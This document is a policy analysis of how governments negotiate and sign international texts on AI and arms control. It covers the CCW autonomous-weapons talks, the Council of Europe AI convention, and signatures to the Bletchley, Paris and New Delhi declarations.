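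Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, since a single one caused the deadlock each time. That explanation may be too simple, because Viet mentioned difficulties with more than one section, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The last unresolved dispute gets the blame, and nobody learns whether the others would also have prevented consensus.

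Opinions also differ on how much the failure matters. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the missing document a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). The treaty's obligations remain in force without a final document, but Russia, which caused the previous failure, has an interest in playing this one down.

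### Eleven principles on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are usually described as systems that, once activated, can find and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

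In 2019, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, including that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles also say that states should review new weapons for legality and assess their risks, that nobody should describe the technology as if it were human, that peaceful uses should not be hampered, and that the CCW is the right place to discuss the subject. None of them bans a weapon or creates a clearly new duty, and human control appears only in the phrase "human command and control". The principles have still been useful as agreed language. The 2024 Seoul Blueprint on military AI, for example, contains nearly the same words about machines and responsibility.

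The next attempt, at the December 2021 review conference, failed to start treaty negotiations. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, named the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents.

### "Control" or "judgment"

The longest dispute over vocabulary is about what people must do when a machine applies force. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many governments took it up. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive.

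Some warships have guns that automatically fire at incoming missiles. The captain uses judgment to decide when and where to switch the gun on, but doesn't choose the individual targets. This is plainly acceptable under the American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Whether the captain has "meaningful control" depends on how strictly one reads "meaningful", and a strict reading could rule out weapons that navies have used for decades. Neither adjective has an agreed definition, so most of the argument is about which one a court or a critic would read more strictly.

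In 2023, the parties instructed a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Supporters of a treaty could read "instrument" as a treaty, but opponents didn't have to. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept the results in a "rolling text", which he revised after each session. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes who disagreed with what in 2025.

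| Question | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Should the definition cover only "lethal" systems? | Yes: China, Israel, Russia, United States | No: most other states |
| Must a system "identify" targets, as well as select and engage them, to count? | Yes: India, Japan, Singapore | No: New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, United Kingdom and most others |
| Does existing law already require human control and judgment? | Yes: Austria, Pakistan, the Red Cross | No: United States |

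The answers to the first two questions determine which weapons a future agreement would cover. A definition limited to "lethal" systems might leave out a drone that only wounds people or destroys buildings. The states that wanted the word "identify" included worried that without it the rules would cover ordinary guided missiles.

On the third, the chair had tried to settle the old dispute by using both nouns, in "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states accepted the phrase, although India and Israel had reservations, partly over whether it would apply at every stage from design to use. Governments then disagreed about the phrase's legal status. The United States was willing to treat control and judgment as useful guidance on obeying the law, but not as legal requirements.

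Support for moving to negotiations grew anyway. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The expert group adopted its final report in early September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards treaty talks, agreed by nearly 130 countries. *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, stressed that negotiators had removed wording on human control and protection. Both descriptions are fair, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took a position between them, saying that the report did not fully reflect the group's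 progress but was enough to start negotiations.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, had to decide whether to negotiate a legally binding protocol, as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed. Russia held up the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), and some of the bargaining then took place in private.

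*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but he describes the sequence of texts in detail.

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | negotiate by 2028 | a legally binding protocol |
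| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | negotiate | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" |

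Thursday's alternative, "consider and formulate", came from the expert group's 2023 mandate. States had already agreed to that wording, but adopting it would have meant repeating the previous three years. The term "framework protocol", which appeared on Friday, seems to have puzzled almost everyone, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols under it. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions" in the last hours, and delegates said informally that its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

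The American role in that last night is less clear. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), said beforehand that both countries looked set to oppose the proposal, and Løvold blames both. But the specific objections he describes on Saturday morning are all Russian. If the United States shared them, it didn't need to say so, because one country's objection is enough to block consensus.

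The Geneva decision is weak because "an instrument" might never become a treaty, not because it uses the verb "elaborate". In 2019, a Russian-sponsored General Assembly resolution set up a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. Løvold also points out that any state can still veto a binding protocol when the work is done.

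The decision goes further than the old mandate because states must now produce an instrument, rather than only elements of one, with a target date of 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, thought states were putting the problem off for two more years. They disagree mostly about whether Russia and the United States will accept in 2028 what they refused in 2026, and Fihn has the better evidence on that. States that give up on the CCW could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did with the 1997 ban on landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Those treaties have many members, but the United States, Russia and China have not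 joined them.

### Helsinki, where the text was used against its signatories

A text agreed by consensus can include commitments that a powerful state dislikes, although one would not expect this judging by Geneva. The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Thirty-five states, including the Soviet Union and the United States, negotiated it for almost two years, and each could block any sentence. The non-binding text still included a promise to "respect human rights and fundamental freedoms", which the Soviet government was breaking at the time and had no intention of keeping.

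Moscow accepted this because it badly wanted the same document to give Western recognition to the borders that the Second World War had left in Europe. Western governments used their veto to make that recognition depend on Moscow's acceptance. They also qualified the recognition. West Germany, which hoped for reunification, insisted on a sentence saying that frontiers could change "by peaceful means and by agreement", and negotiators argued even over where to put its comma.

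The Soviet leaders debated the human-rights passages before signing. Foreign minister Andrei Gromyko reassured colleagues by saying, "We are masters in our own house," according to the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. His prediction was reasonable because the promise was non-binding, no court could apply it, and another passage ruled out interference in a state's internal affairs.

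Gromyko underestimated two less prominent provisions. One committed each government to publish the full text at home, and *Pravda* printed it. The other confirmed the right of individuals "to know and act upon" their rights. In May 1976, the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to document violations of the Final Act and report them to the governments that had signed it. Similar groups followed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia, and in January 1977 the Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77 also cited the Final Act. These dissidents could say they were only asking the state to keep commitments it had signed.

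The third useful provision was a follow-up meeting, scheduled for Belgrade in 1977, where the American delegation used the dissidents' reports to raise individual cases. The meeting's concluding document, also adopted by consensus, did not mention human rights, so its wording alone would have suggested a Soviet success. But the meetings continued in Madrid and then in Vienna, where in 1989 governments agreed that they had to answer one another's questions about human-rights cases.

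The Helsinki Final Act did not protect the people who first used its text. The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in 1977 and sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp, and by 1982 they had forced the Moscow group to disband. Historians disagree about how much the Final Act contributed to the end of communist rule, compared with economic decline and Gorbachev's choices. The more modest claim that this non-binding promise gave domestic critics and foreign governments a standard the signatories could not easily disown is well supported.

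AI declarations mostly lack what made this possible. They contain few commitments to individuals, so hardly anyone can complain that a government has broken a promise made to them. The Paris Call's commitment to give whistleblowers protected channels comes closest to an exception. No AI summit has scheduled a meeting to examine whether signatories kept the promises made at the previous summit.

### Does a veto or an open list reveal more?

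A failed review conference produces no agreed text, while an AI summit with an open list of supporters nearly always produces one, even if some powers don't support it. But the failed conference can tell outsiders more about the dispute. After the 2022 conference, outsiders knew which passage Russia had rejected. When the United States and China stayed off the list for the declaration on military AI in A Coruña, outsiders couldn't tell from the list which of the declaration's 28 paragraphs either country disliked, or whether the wording was the reason at all.

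Outsiders learn more about the other states from an open list than from consensus. In the earlier example, five hypothetical states have limits of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Their consensus text, of strength 2, shows only that no state's limit is below 2. If a host with an open list published a text of strength 5, the signatures would separate the two states with limits below 5 from the three at or above it. Consensus hides these differences when it succeeds, and when it fails it exposes one or two objectors while the other states can keep quiet.

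Recorded votes show which states oppose a text and when a state changes its position, but states that vote against a text make no commitment by doing so. In 2024, the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI. The next year it voted against a similar one, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Its delegation said the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

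Arms-control diplomats have also recorded disagreement inside a consensus text. At the 1985 NPT conference, the United States and the United Kingdom would not join the others in regretting that there was still no ban on nuclear tests. The final declaration, which all parties adopted, attributes the regret to the conference "except for certain States", whose view follows in the next subparagraph. No AI summit has published a declaration that records dissent in this way.

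## Which states remove which language?

No AI declaration records dissent, so outsiders have to work out from other evidence which government objected to a phrase. The evidence comes in five kinds, listed here from strongest to weakest:

1. Formal amendments and recorded votes put a state's name next to exact words, as when Russia tried to add a paragraph on domestic jurisdiction to the UN's Pact for the Future.
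2. Explanations of position contain a government's own reasons, though it picks them with an audience in mind.
3. Leaked drafts and comments reveal what a government asked for in private, if someone has recorded whose comments they are. The leaked Bletchley draft lacks that information, so it shows what changed but not who changed it.
4. Anonymous press reports are often the only account of the bargaining. The people who talk to reporters usually took part in it and may want to blame the other side.
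5. The list of signatories supports only guesses, because governments sign for many reasons.

The strongest evidence comes disproportionately from states that lost negotiations. A government that gets a phrase deleted in a private meeting has no need to propose an amendment or explain its objection. Russia's objections are well documented partly because it had to raise them openly and was outvoted. The United States or the EU may have removed far more language with almost no record of it.

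### Companies and the Council of Europe's AI convention

The best-documented argument over a single AI clause took place at the Council of Europe, during negotiations on a binding treaty. In 2022 the 46-member organisation set up a committee to write a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Canada, Israel and Japan took part as observers. The Council of Europe had just expelled Russia, and China did not take part, so the talks don't show which language either country would try to remove.

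American negotiators wanted the treaty to cover only governments. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (June 2023) quoted a US proposal that limited the treaty to AI systems used "by or on behalf of the Party". Under the proposal, a government could choose to cover its companies too by making a public declaration.

Treaties normally use an opt-out, as Euractiv pointed out, and apply in full unless a government asks for an exemption. Under an opt-in, the treaty would cover a country's companies only if its government submitted a declaration. A government could therefore exempt its companies by doing nothing, which would spare it the embarrassment of announcing the exemption.

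The Council of Europe (2023) published a draft on 18 December with three options for the clause, without identifying who had proposed each one. The table shows them beside the other versions.

| Version | What a government would owe on private companies |
|---|---|
| US proposal, June 2023 | nothing, unless it opts in |
| Draft, Option A, December 2023 | the same duties as for public bodies |
| Draft, Option B | "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention" |
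| Draft, Option C | "steps to address progressively risks and impacts" |
| EU offer, January 2024 | full duties, unless it opts out |
| Final treaty, 2024 | it "shall address risks and impacts", by a method it must declare |

Options B and C partly accommodate Washington's wish for an opt-in, though none of the draft's options is one. Their wording resembles that of the 1966 UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, in which each government "undertakes to take steps" to achieve rights such as health and education "progressively", as its means allow. Under Option C, a government could have applied the treaty to its police force immediately and to its AI companies eventually.

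The talks stalled at the committee's meeting of 23 to 26 January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. (Akin Gump lists the United Kingdom as an observer, but it is a full member of the Council of Europe.) The European Commission offered an opt-out, which Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* describes as an attempt to address American concerns. During the last round in March, CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* reported that the treaty was close to collapse and that the Americans had nearly won their exemption.

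The final text of the Council of Europe convention requires every government that joins to apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each government must declare when it signs or ratifies whether it will apply the treaty's own obligations or take "other appropriate measures". It can amend the declaration later, so a new government can switch.

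Critics thought the United States had won. Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* noted reports that states could "pick and choose". The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, whose members come from national parliaments, unanimously approved an opinion describing the separate treatment of companies as "a significant loophole". The critics have a point, because a government could call almost anything an appropriate measure. Still, the clause is stronger than the American proposal, under which a government that said nothing would have had no obligation.

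The threat got all five objectors a treaty they would sign. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, alongside the EU, according to the European Commission (2025). Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The Commission plans to declare that the EU will apply the treaty's obligations to companies through its AI Act, the strict approach that the EU could not get everyone to accept.

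The evidence against Washington is about as strong as it can be without a vote, because a journalist saw the proposal and other outlets reported the same demand. But the later reports may not be independent of one another. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv, also leaked the March 2024 draft, according to CADE's *Council of Europe* (2024). The evidence on the other four governments is mostly press reports that they sided with Washington.

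The December draft also had four versions of an exemption for national security. Three of them, including the one closest to the final wording, protected "essential" national security interests. The treaty published by the Council of Europe (2024) omits "essential", which widens the exemption. No public account attributes the change to a government. The EU had little reason to resist, since its own AI Act excludes national security. The draft's only proposal on defence was to exclude it completely. Military use is the one subject that governments on all sides seem happy to keep out of civilian AI texts.

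### The United States before and after January 2025

The fight over companies took place under the Biden administration, so American resistance to international rules for AI firms did not start with Trump. The same administration also promoted language on human rights and "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which it wrote into the General Assembly's first resolution on AI.

Washington objected to more language after January 2025. Some of the evidence comes from comparing the Paris statement, which the United States did not sign, with the New Delhi declaration, which it did. The table takes the Paris text from the Council of the EU's papers and the New Delhi text from India's Ministry of External Affairs.

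| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | "human rights based" AI | no mention |
| Gender and inclusion | "gender equality", "inclusive" | no mention |
| Climate and sustainability | "sustainable for people and the planet" | energy-efficient AI systems |
| Sovereignty | countries' "ownership of their transition strategies" | "respecting national sovereignty" |
| Development | help with "capacity-building" | affordable access to AI resources, training |
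| Export restrictions | no mention | "removing structural barriers" to research infrastructure |
| Role of the UN | supports the Dialogue and the scientific panel | no mention |
| Catastrophic risk | no mention | no mention |
| Military use | a footnote limits the text to civil uses | no mention |
| Open models | a focus, "in compliance with countries frameworks" | useful "where appropriate" |

The Paris aim of "avoiding market concentration" also disappeared. Commentators rarely mention this omission, although the companies that dominate the market are mostly American. Because so many phrases were dropped at once, it's impossible to tell from the two texts which omissions mattered to Washington, or whether India left some out for its own reasons.

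The United States put its objection to a UN role on record when it voted against the UN panel's members and explained why. Its domestic policy suggests that it also objects to language on gender and climate. On its first day, the Trump administration ordered an end to federal diversity programmes and a withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. For human rights, there is little evidence beyond the comparison itself.

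Sovereignty is the only contested subject on which the wording became more explicit, probably because governments could all sign a text about "respecting national sovereignty" while meaning different things by it. DGA Group reports that Macron spoke in New Delhi about not depending on a "totally U.S." or "totally Chinese" model. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, defined sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology", which for many countries would mean buying American technology. Russian diplomats use the word to tell other states not to interfere.

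### How the EU agrees its line

The EU's objections are harder to trace to a particular government, because the 27 governments agree on a common position before the Commission speaks for them. The rules come from a dispute over Swiss payments to Croatia. An addendum to a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland covered these payments, and in 2013 the Commission authorised its signing without asking the Council, where the governments sit. The Commission argued that it needed no approval when a text matched existing EU policy. The Council sued, with ten governments intervening on its side, and won in July 2016.

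The Council's legal service explains the ruling in *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (Council of the EU, 2016). Signing a non-binding text is always an act of policy, so the governments must authorise it. They must also authorise the opening of talks. Approving the negotiating aims does not count as approving the result, even if the result matches them exactly. The ruling covers multilateral texts as well as bilateral ones.

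The EU member states' ambassadors authorised negotiations on the New Delhi declaration on 28 January 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record, Permanent Representatives Committee* (2026). Their officials received the revised declaration on 10 February, so the Commission had 13 days of formal authority to negotiate. The Council's record of 18 February shows that the ambassadors approved the text that day and sent it to a written procedure, in which governments reply without meeting.

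Both times the AI declaration was on the list of items that ambassadors approve without discussion. They do sometimes discuss non-binding texts. On 28 January, for example, they exchanged views on a planned memorandum with the United States on critical minerals. No statement by a member state on the AI declaration appears in either record, although Italy had attached one to the Paris text. All 27 governments may have been content with the declaration, or they may not have thought it worth an objection.

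The procedure fixes the text early and probably affects its wording too. The Commission has to get the text past 27 governments quickly, so its safest option is to ask for phrases they have accepted before. The New Delhi promise to complement existing international initiatives may be an example, since the Paris statement had called for "ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication". That wording also fits the EU's reported reservation in New Delhi about duplicating UN work.

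Elsewhere the EU adds language on rights. At the UN's Global Dialogue, it called for AI that protects "children's rights, safety, well-being, and development", according to the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the endorsement as a commitment to "strengthening global AI governance", though the declaration never uses the word "governance".

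### Britain and Japan

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe the United Kingdom as "less cautious than the EU but more willing to address risks than the US". That description fits Bletchley, where Sunak pushed for the word "catastrophic", better than the convention talks, where the same government reportedly sided with Washington. The two positions are easier to reconcile in light of British domestic policy, since the government wrote in July 2022 that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". A government with that view can warn about dangerous models and still resist a treaty that covers how companies design them.

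Labour won the 2024 election after promising to regulate the most advanced AI systems, but Ritchie and colleagues found that it had not yet done so. Internationally, it signed the convention, did not sign the Paris summit statement, and then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which mentions neither safety nor risk. Under Burnham, Britain also seems to have signed the Paris Call, which mentions loss of control. The change of party in 2024 seems to have altered British language less than the events of 2026 did.

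Japan signed the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts, so its signatures are little guide to what it opposes. It has spent two years promoting the G7 code, which reflects its preference for voluntary guidance. The best evidence that it resisted anything in a civilian text is that Akin Gump names it among the countries that "threatened not to sign" the convention, and there the United States led the resistance.

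### China and Russia

Despite China's importance, no published draft of an AI summit text seems to attribute a deletion to it. Its preferences are clearest in the General Assembly resolution it wrote, which includes the phrase "non-discriminatory business environment", and in its description of the UN as the "main channel" for digital governance.

The New Delhi phrase about "removing structural barriers" to research infrastructure would suit a government that objects to American limits on chip sales, but it could equally refer to high prices and unreliable electricity. China is unlikely to have written it, since DGA Group reports that few Chinese representatives came to the summit, which fell in the week of the Lunar New Year. India had its own reasons to want the phrase, and Washington could sign it because it doesn't specify which barriers.

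Russia's objections to UN interference in domestic affairs and to negotiating limits on autonomous weapons are better documented, but they have little to do with civilian AI. Russia was not on the Bletchley or Paris list, but it signed in New Delhi, where its digital minister spoke in the leaders' session, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary*. The New Delhi declaration does not cover the subjects on which Russia usually objects.

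### India and the Group of 77

The Group of 77 wants wording on development and has won some, notably the clause on capacity in the resolution on the UN panel. The group speaks through one delegation, which hides a lot of disagreement among its members. India is a member, but on the sidelines of its own summit it also signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American-led text on AI supply chains that most of the group's members have not joined.

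As host, India put affordable access to AI at the front of the New Delhi declaration. The declaration describes open-source AI, which India cared about, as useful only "where appropriate". Open models have supporters in several camps, including Chinese laboratories, which dominate the field according to DGA Group. No draft shows who wanted the qualifier.

A host can also remove a subject by never putting it in the draft. Natorski finds that governments' AI texts usually set opportunities against risks, but the New Delhi declaration mostly covers opportunities. DGA Group reports that biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events but hardly at all among the leaders. If India never put those risks in the draft, no state removed them. Inclusion, by contrast, appears in the separate commitments that AI companies signed in New Delhi, which cover linguistic diversity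 and cultural inclusion. Washington did not have to accept that wording because the companies, not governments, made the commitments.

### States that let others object

A government that dislikes a phrase doesn't need to object if another government is already objecting. In the convention talks, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom may have wanted the exemption for companies as much as the United States did, or they may have been supporting an ally, with little to lose themselves.

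A quieter state's response when a more vocal one objects to something else can sometimes show whether the quieter state's objections are its own. When the United States did not sign the Paris statement in 2025, Canada and Japan signed, while Israel and the United Kingdom did not. Canada and Japan therefore do not always follow the United States, which makes it a little more likely that their objection to covering companies was their own.

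When a vocal objector is absent, other states that share its objections have to raise them themselves. The United States stayed away from the climate summit in Belém, so the Arab states and Russia had to oppose the fossil fuel roadmap without it. AI negotiations have not yet had a comparable test. If a future American government accepted a role for the UN, observers would find out how many of the 72 states that did not vote on the scientific panel had shared American doubts.

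The table summarizes these patterns. Its last column refers to the evidence for who wanted the wording. This evidence is often better for language a state adds than for language it resists.

| Actor | Language favoured | Language resisted | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to January 2025 | "safe, secure and trustworthy", human rights | treaty duties for private companies | strong: own resolution, leaked proposal |
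| United States, since January 2025 | adoption, voluntary measures | a UN role, "global governance"; probably gender, inclusion and climate | strong on the UN (votes and statements), inference on the rest |
| EU | human rights, children's rights, complementing the UN | exemptions for companies, duplication of UN work | good on companies, one unsourced report on duplication |
| United Kingdom | "catastrophic" risk, in 2023 | treaty duties for private companies | moderate: press reports and its own policy papers |
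| China | non-discriminatory access, the UN as "main channel" | little documented in civilian texts | strong on what it adds, very weak on deletions |
| Russia | domestic jurisdiction, talks between governments | "negotiate" and "prohibitions" on autonomous weapons | strong on the UN (formal amendment and vote), reported by participants on weapons |
| India | affordable access, national sovereignty | none documented on civilian AI | weak: inferred from its text as host |
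| Group of 77 | capacity building, computing power | none documented on AI | moderate: group statements and successive UN drafts |
| Japan | voluntary guidance for developers | treaty duties for private companies | weak: named in press reports |

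## How are refusals to sign read, and what do they mean?

A government can be missing from a list of signatories without having refused to sign. Sometimes the host didn't ask it to. Most countries, for example, were not asked to sign the leaders' declaration in Seoul in May 2024. New Zealand's absence from the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 was not an objection. It did not attend that summit, but it signed the ministers' statement in Seoul and joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024.

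Other governments haven't signed because they are still waiting for approval at home, and readers of the list can't tell them apart from governments that dislike the text. Hosts therefore tend to keep their lists open. Macron said in February 2025 that countries could still sign the Paris statement in the hours after the summit, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. The Finnish president's office likewise invited leaders of other countries to endorse the Call for Control.

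The list of signatories to the Paris Call of November 2026 seems to have grown overnight. The copy that Canada's Prime Minister published on 9 November lists six governments, with a note that the statement "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated". The copy that the Dutch government published the next morning lists nine, including the United Kingdom. The Canadian copy also lacks the word "verification" in a sentence on urgent priorities where the French and Dutch copies have it, so Canada probably published a slightly earlier version. Reports of six signatories, without Britain, most likely relied on the Canadian list.

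A government can also let a text pass and then disown it, as Russia did with the UN's Pact for the Future in 2024, in which case the record shows more agreement than there was.

A government has refused to sign only if it had the text, had the chance to sign and chose not to. The clearest examples on civilian AI are the American and British decisions not to sign in Paris in 2025.

### Paris, 2025: too much in the text, or too little?

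The press mostly covered the two decisions as one event. City AM wrote that the decisions put "further clear water" between the economic approaches of the United States and the EU, which groups Britain with the United States. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), published by the German broadcaster DW, also puts both countries in its headline but covers their reasons separately.

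CSIS noted at the time that the US and UK had nearly opposite reasons for not signing. The US reportedly objected to the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The UK objected to omissions, with a government spokesman saying that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security".

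Britain gave its reasons on the record, while the American objections to particular words come from press reports. In his speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" in general and, as Hallam reports, two EU laws on online content and data protection. The Paris statement mentions neither law and proposes no regulation, so the speech explains the administration's distrust of its European hosts better than its refusal to sign.

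The British complaint described the declaration accurately. A footnote limited the declaration to civil uses, and its language on governance mostly referred to work elsewhere. The spokesman also said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Sustainability was among the themes that reportedly bothered the Americans, so Britain had not simply adopted Washington's objections.

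Some campaigners made a similar complaint but wanted the statement to go further. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits. A government that shared their view could have refused to sign because it wanted a stronger text, like the hypothetical sixth state that won't sign anything weaker than 5.

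Few of the critics quoted in Britain gave the government credit for this. The fact-checking charity Full Fact said the refusal risked undercutting the country's "hard-won credibility as a world leader" on safe and trustworthy AI. Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data said it was unclear whether the government objected to any particular passage or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Mike Bracken, a consultant who works with governments, thought the argument mattered little because the summit's money and institutions were far more important than the communiqué.

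The prime minister's spokesperson made Tennison's suspicion easier to believe by telling journalists that they "were not aware of the US reasons or position", although the American objections were already public. The day before, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had called the United States an "unignorable force" while saying that Britain was still negotiating with the French.

Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration a year later is better evidence, because that text has the same gaps. If the gaps had been decisive in 2025, Britain should have refused again in 2026. The obvious difference is that the United States signed in New Delhi. This supports Tennison's suspicion but doesn't prove it, since the government may have expected less from a summit about adoption, or may have wanted to avoid more criticism at home. Britain also sometimes acts without the United States, as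 it did that same month when it endorsed the A Coruña text on military AI.

### China signs, stays away and signs again

The three governments whose signatures get the most attention are each absent from at least two of the main civilian texts, and each is absent from a different set.

| Text | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | yes | yes | yes |
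| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | yes | yes | no |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | no | no | yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | yes | yes | yes |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | no | not at launch | no |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | no | yes | no |

China sent a representative to the ministers' meeting in Seoul, so it seems to have chosen not to sign the statement. The Chinese government does not appear to have explained why publicly. The size of the group can't be the reason, because almost as many countries signed in Seoul as at Bletchley. Hostility to the host is also unlikely, since Premier Li Qiang travelled to Seoul a few days later for a summit with South Korea and Japan. Beijing was also willing to discuss AI risk, as Chinese and American officials had met in Geneva to discuss it the week before the ministers' meeting.

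The remaining explanations for China's missing signature are the content and the venue. The Seoul ministers promised to identify thresholds for severe risk, which is more specific than anything in the texts that China has signed. The Seoul agenda also relied heavily on AI safety institutes, and China had none at the time. CSIS reports that China announced its own version at the Paris summit nine months later. The venue may have mattered because China was then finishing its own AI resolution for the UN General Assembly, which adopted it six weeks after Seoul. Any of these would explain the missing signature, and all of them could be true.

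According to Hallam, some observers were surprised when China signed in Paris. They had less reason to be than the headlines suggested, because the statement backed the planned UN panel and Dialogue, which China supports, and asked nothing of Chinese developers. Signing also let Beijing appear cooperative on a day when Washington did not. The safety agenda had largely gone from the text by then, though the press could easily have read China's signature as a return to it.

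China's signature in New Delhi probably took even less effort. The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes one participant who described Chinese involvement as "almost nonexistent". A government can evidently endorse a declaration while barely taking part in the meeting that produced it.

### The American signature in New Delhi

On Friday 20 February 2026, Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in a speech, and a day later the United States was on India's list of signatories. The speech was consistent with endorsing the declaration, which contains no provisions for global governance.

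Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) read the text as a sign that the United States may be open to voluntary cooperation, while Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute concluded from the American signature that the text suits the AI industry. Both could be right, if the United States is willing to cooperate on texts that its companies don't object to.

Some of the evidence Brookings offers is weak. Its article notes that Kratsios called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity", but he was describing the administration's work with Congress on a national policy, which is compatible with having no interest in international cooperation. The later record also weighs against the more hopeful reading, since the United States signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call, both of which are non-binding.

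Kak's explanation is incomplete too, because the United States refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement, which also asked nothing of AI companies. Industry approval may be necessary for an American signature under this administration, but it can't be sufficient. The missing references to inclusion and the UN's role probably mattered as well.

Another explanation is that the United States signed as a courtesy to India, the host. On the Friday, the two countries also signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Free Malaysia Today. Brookings describes an American delegation that had come to sell, with a programme to export chips, cloud services and models and new channels to finance the sales. Refusing India's text would have made little sense for a delegation seeking customers. Vance, by contrast,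 had gone to Paris partly to complain about European regulation.

The trade news site MeriTalk made the strongest claim, calling the American signature a sign of "a global shift toward voluntary safety measures". The declaration never mentions safety, so this reading is hard to support.

### Autumn 2026

Neither the United States nor China signed the Call for Control in September. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) concluded that their absence left open whether global rules for frontier AI could ever be effective. That is a fair worry about the Call's effect, but the list of signatories reveals little about why either government didn't sign, and it isn't public whom Finland and Norway asked to sign.

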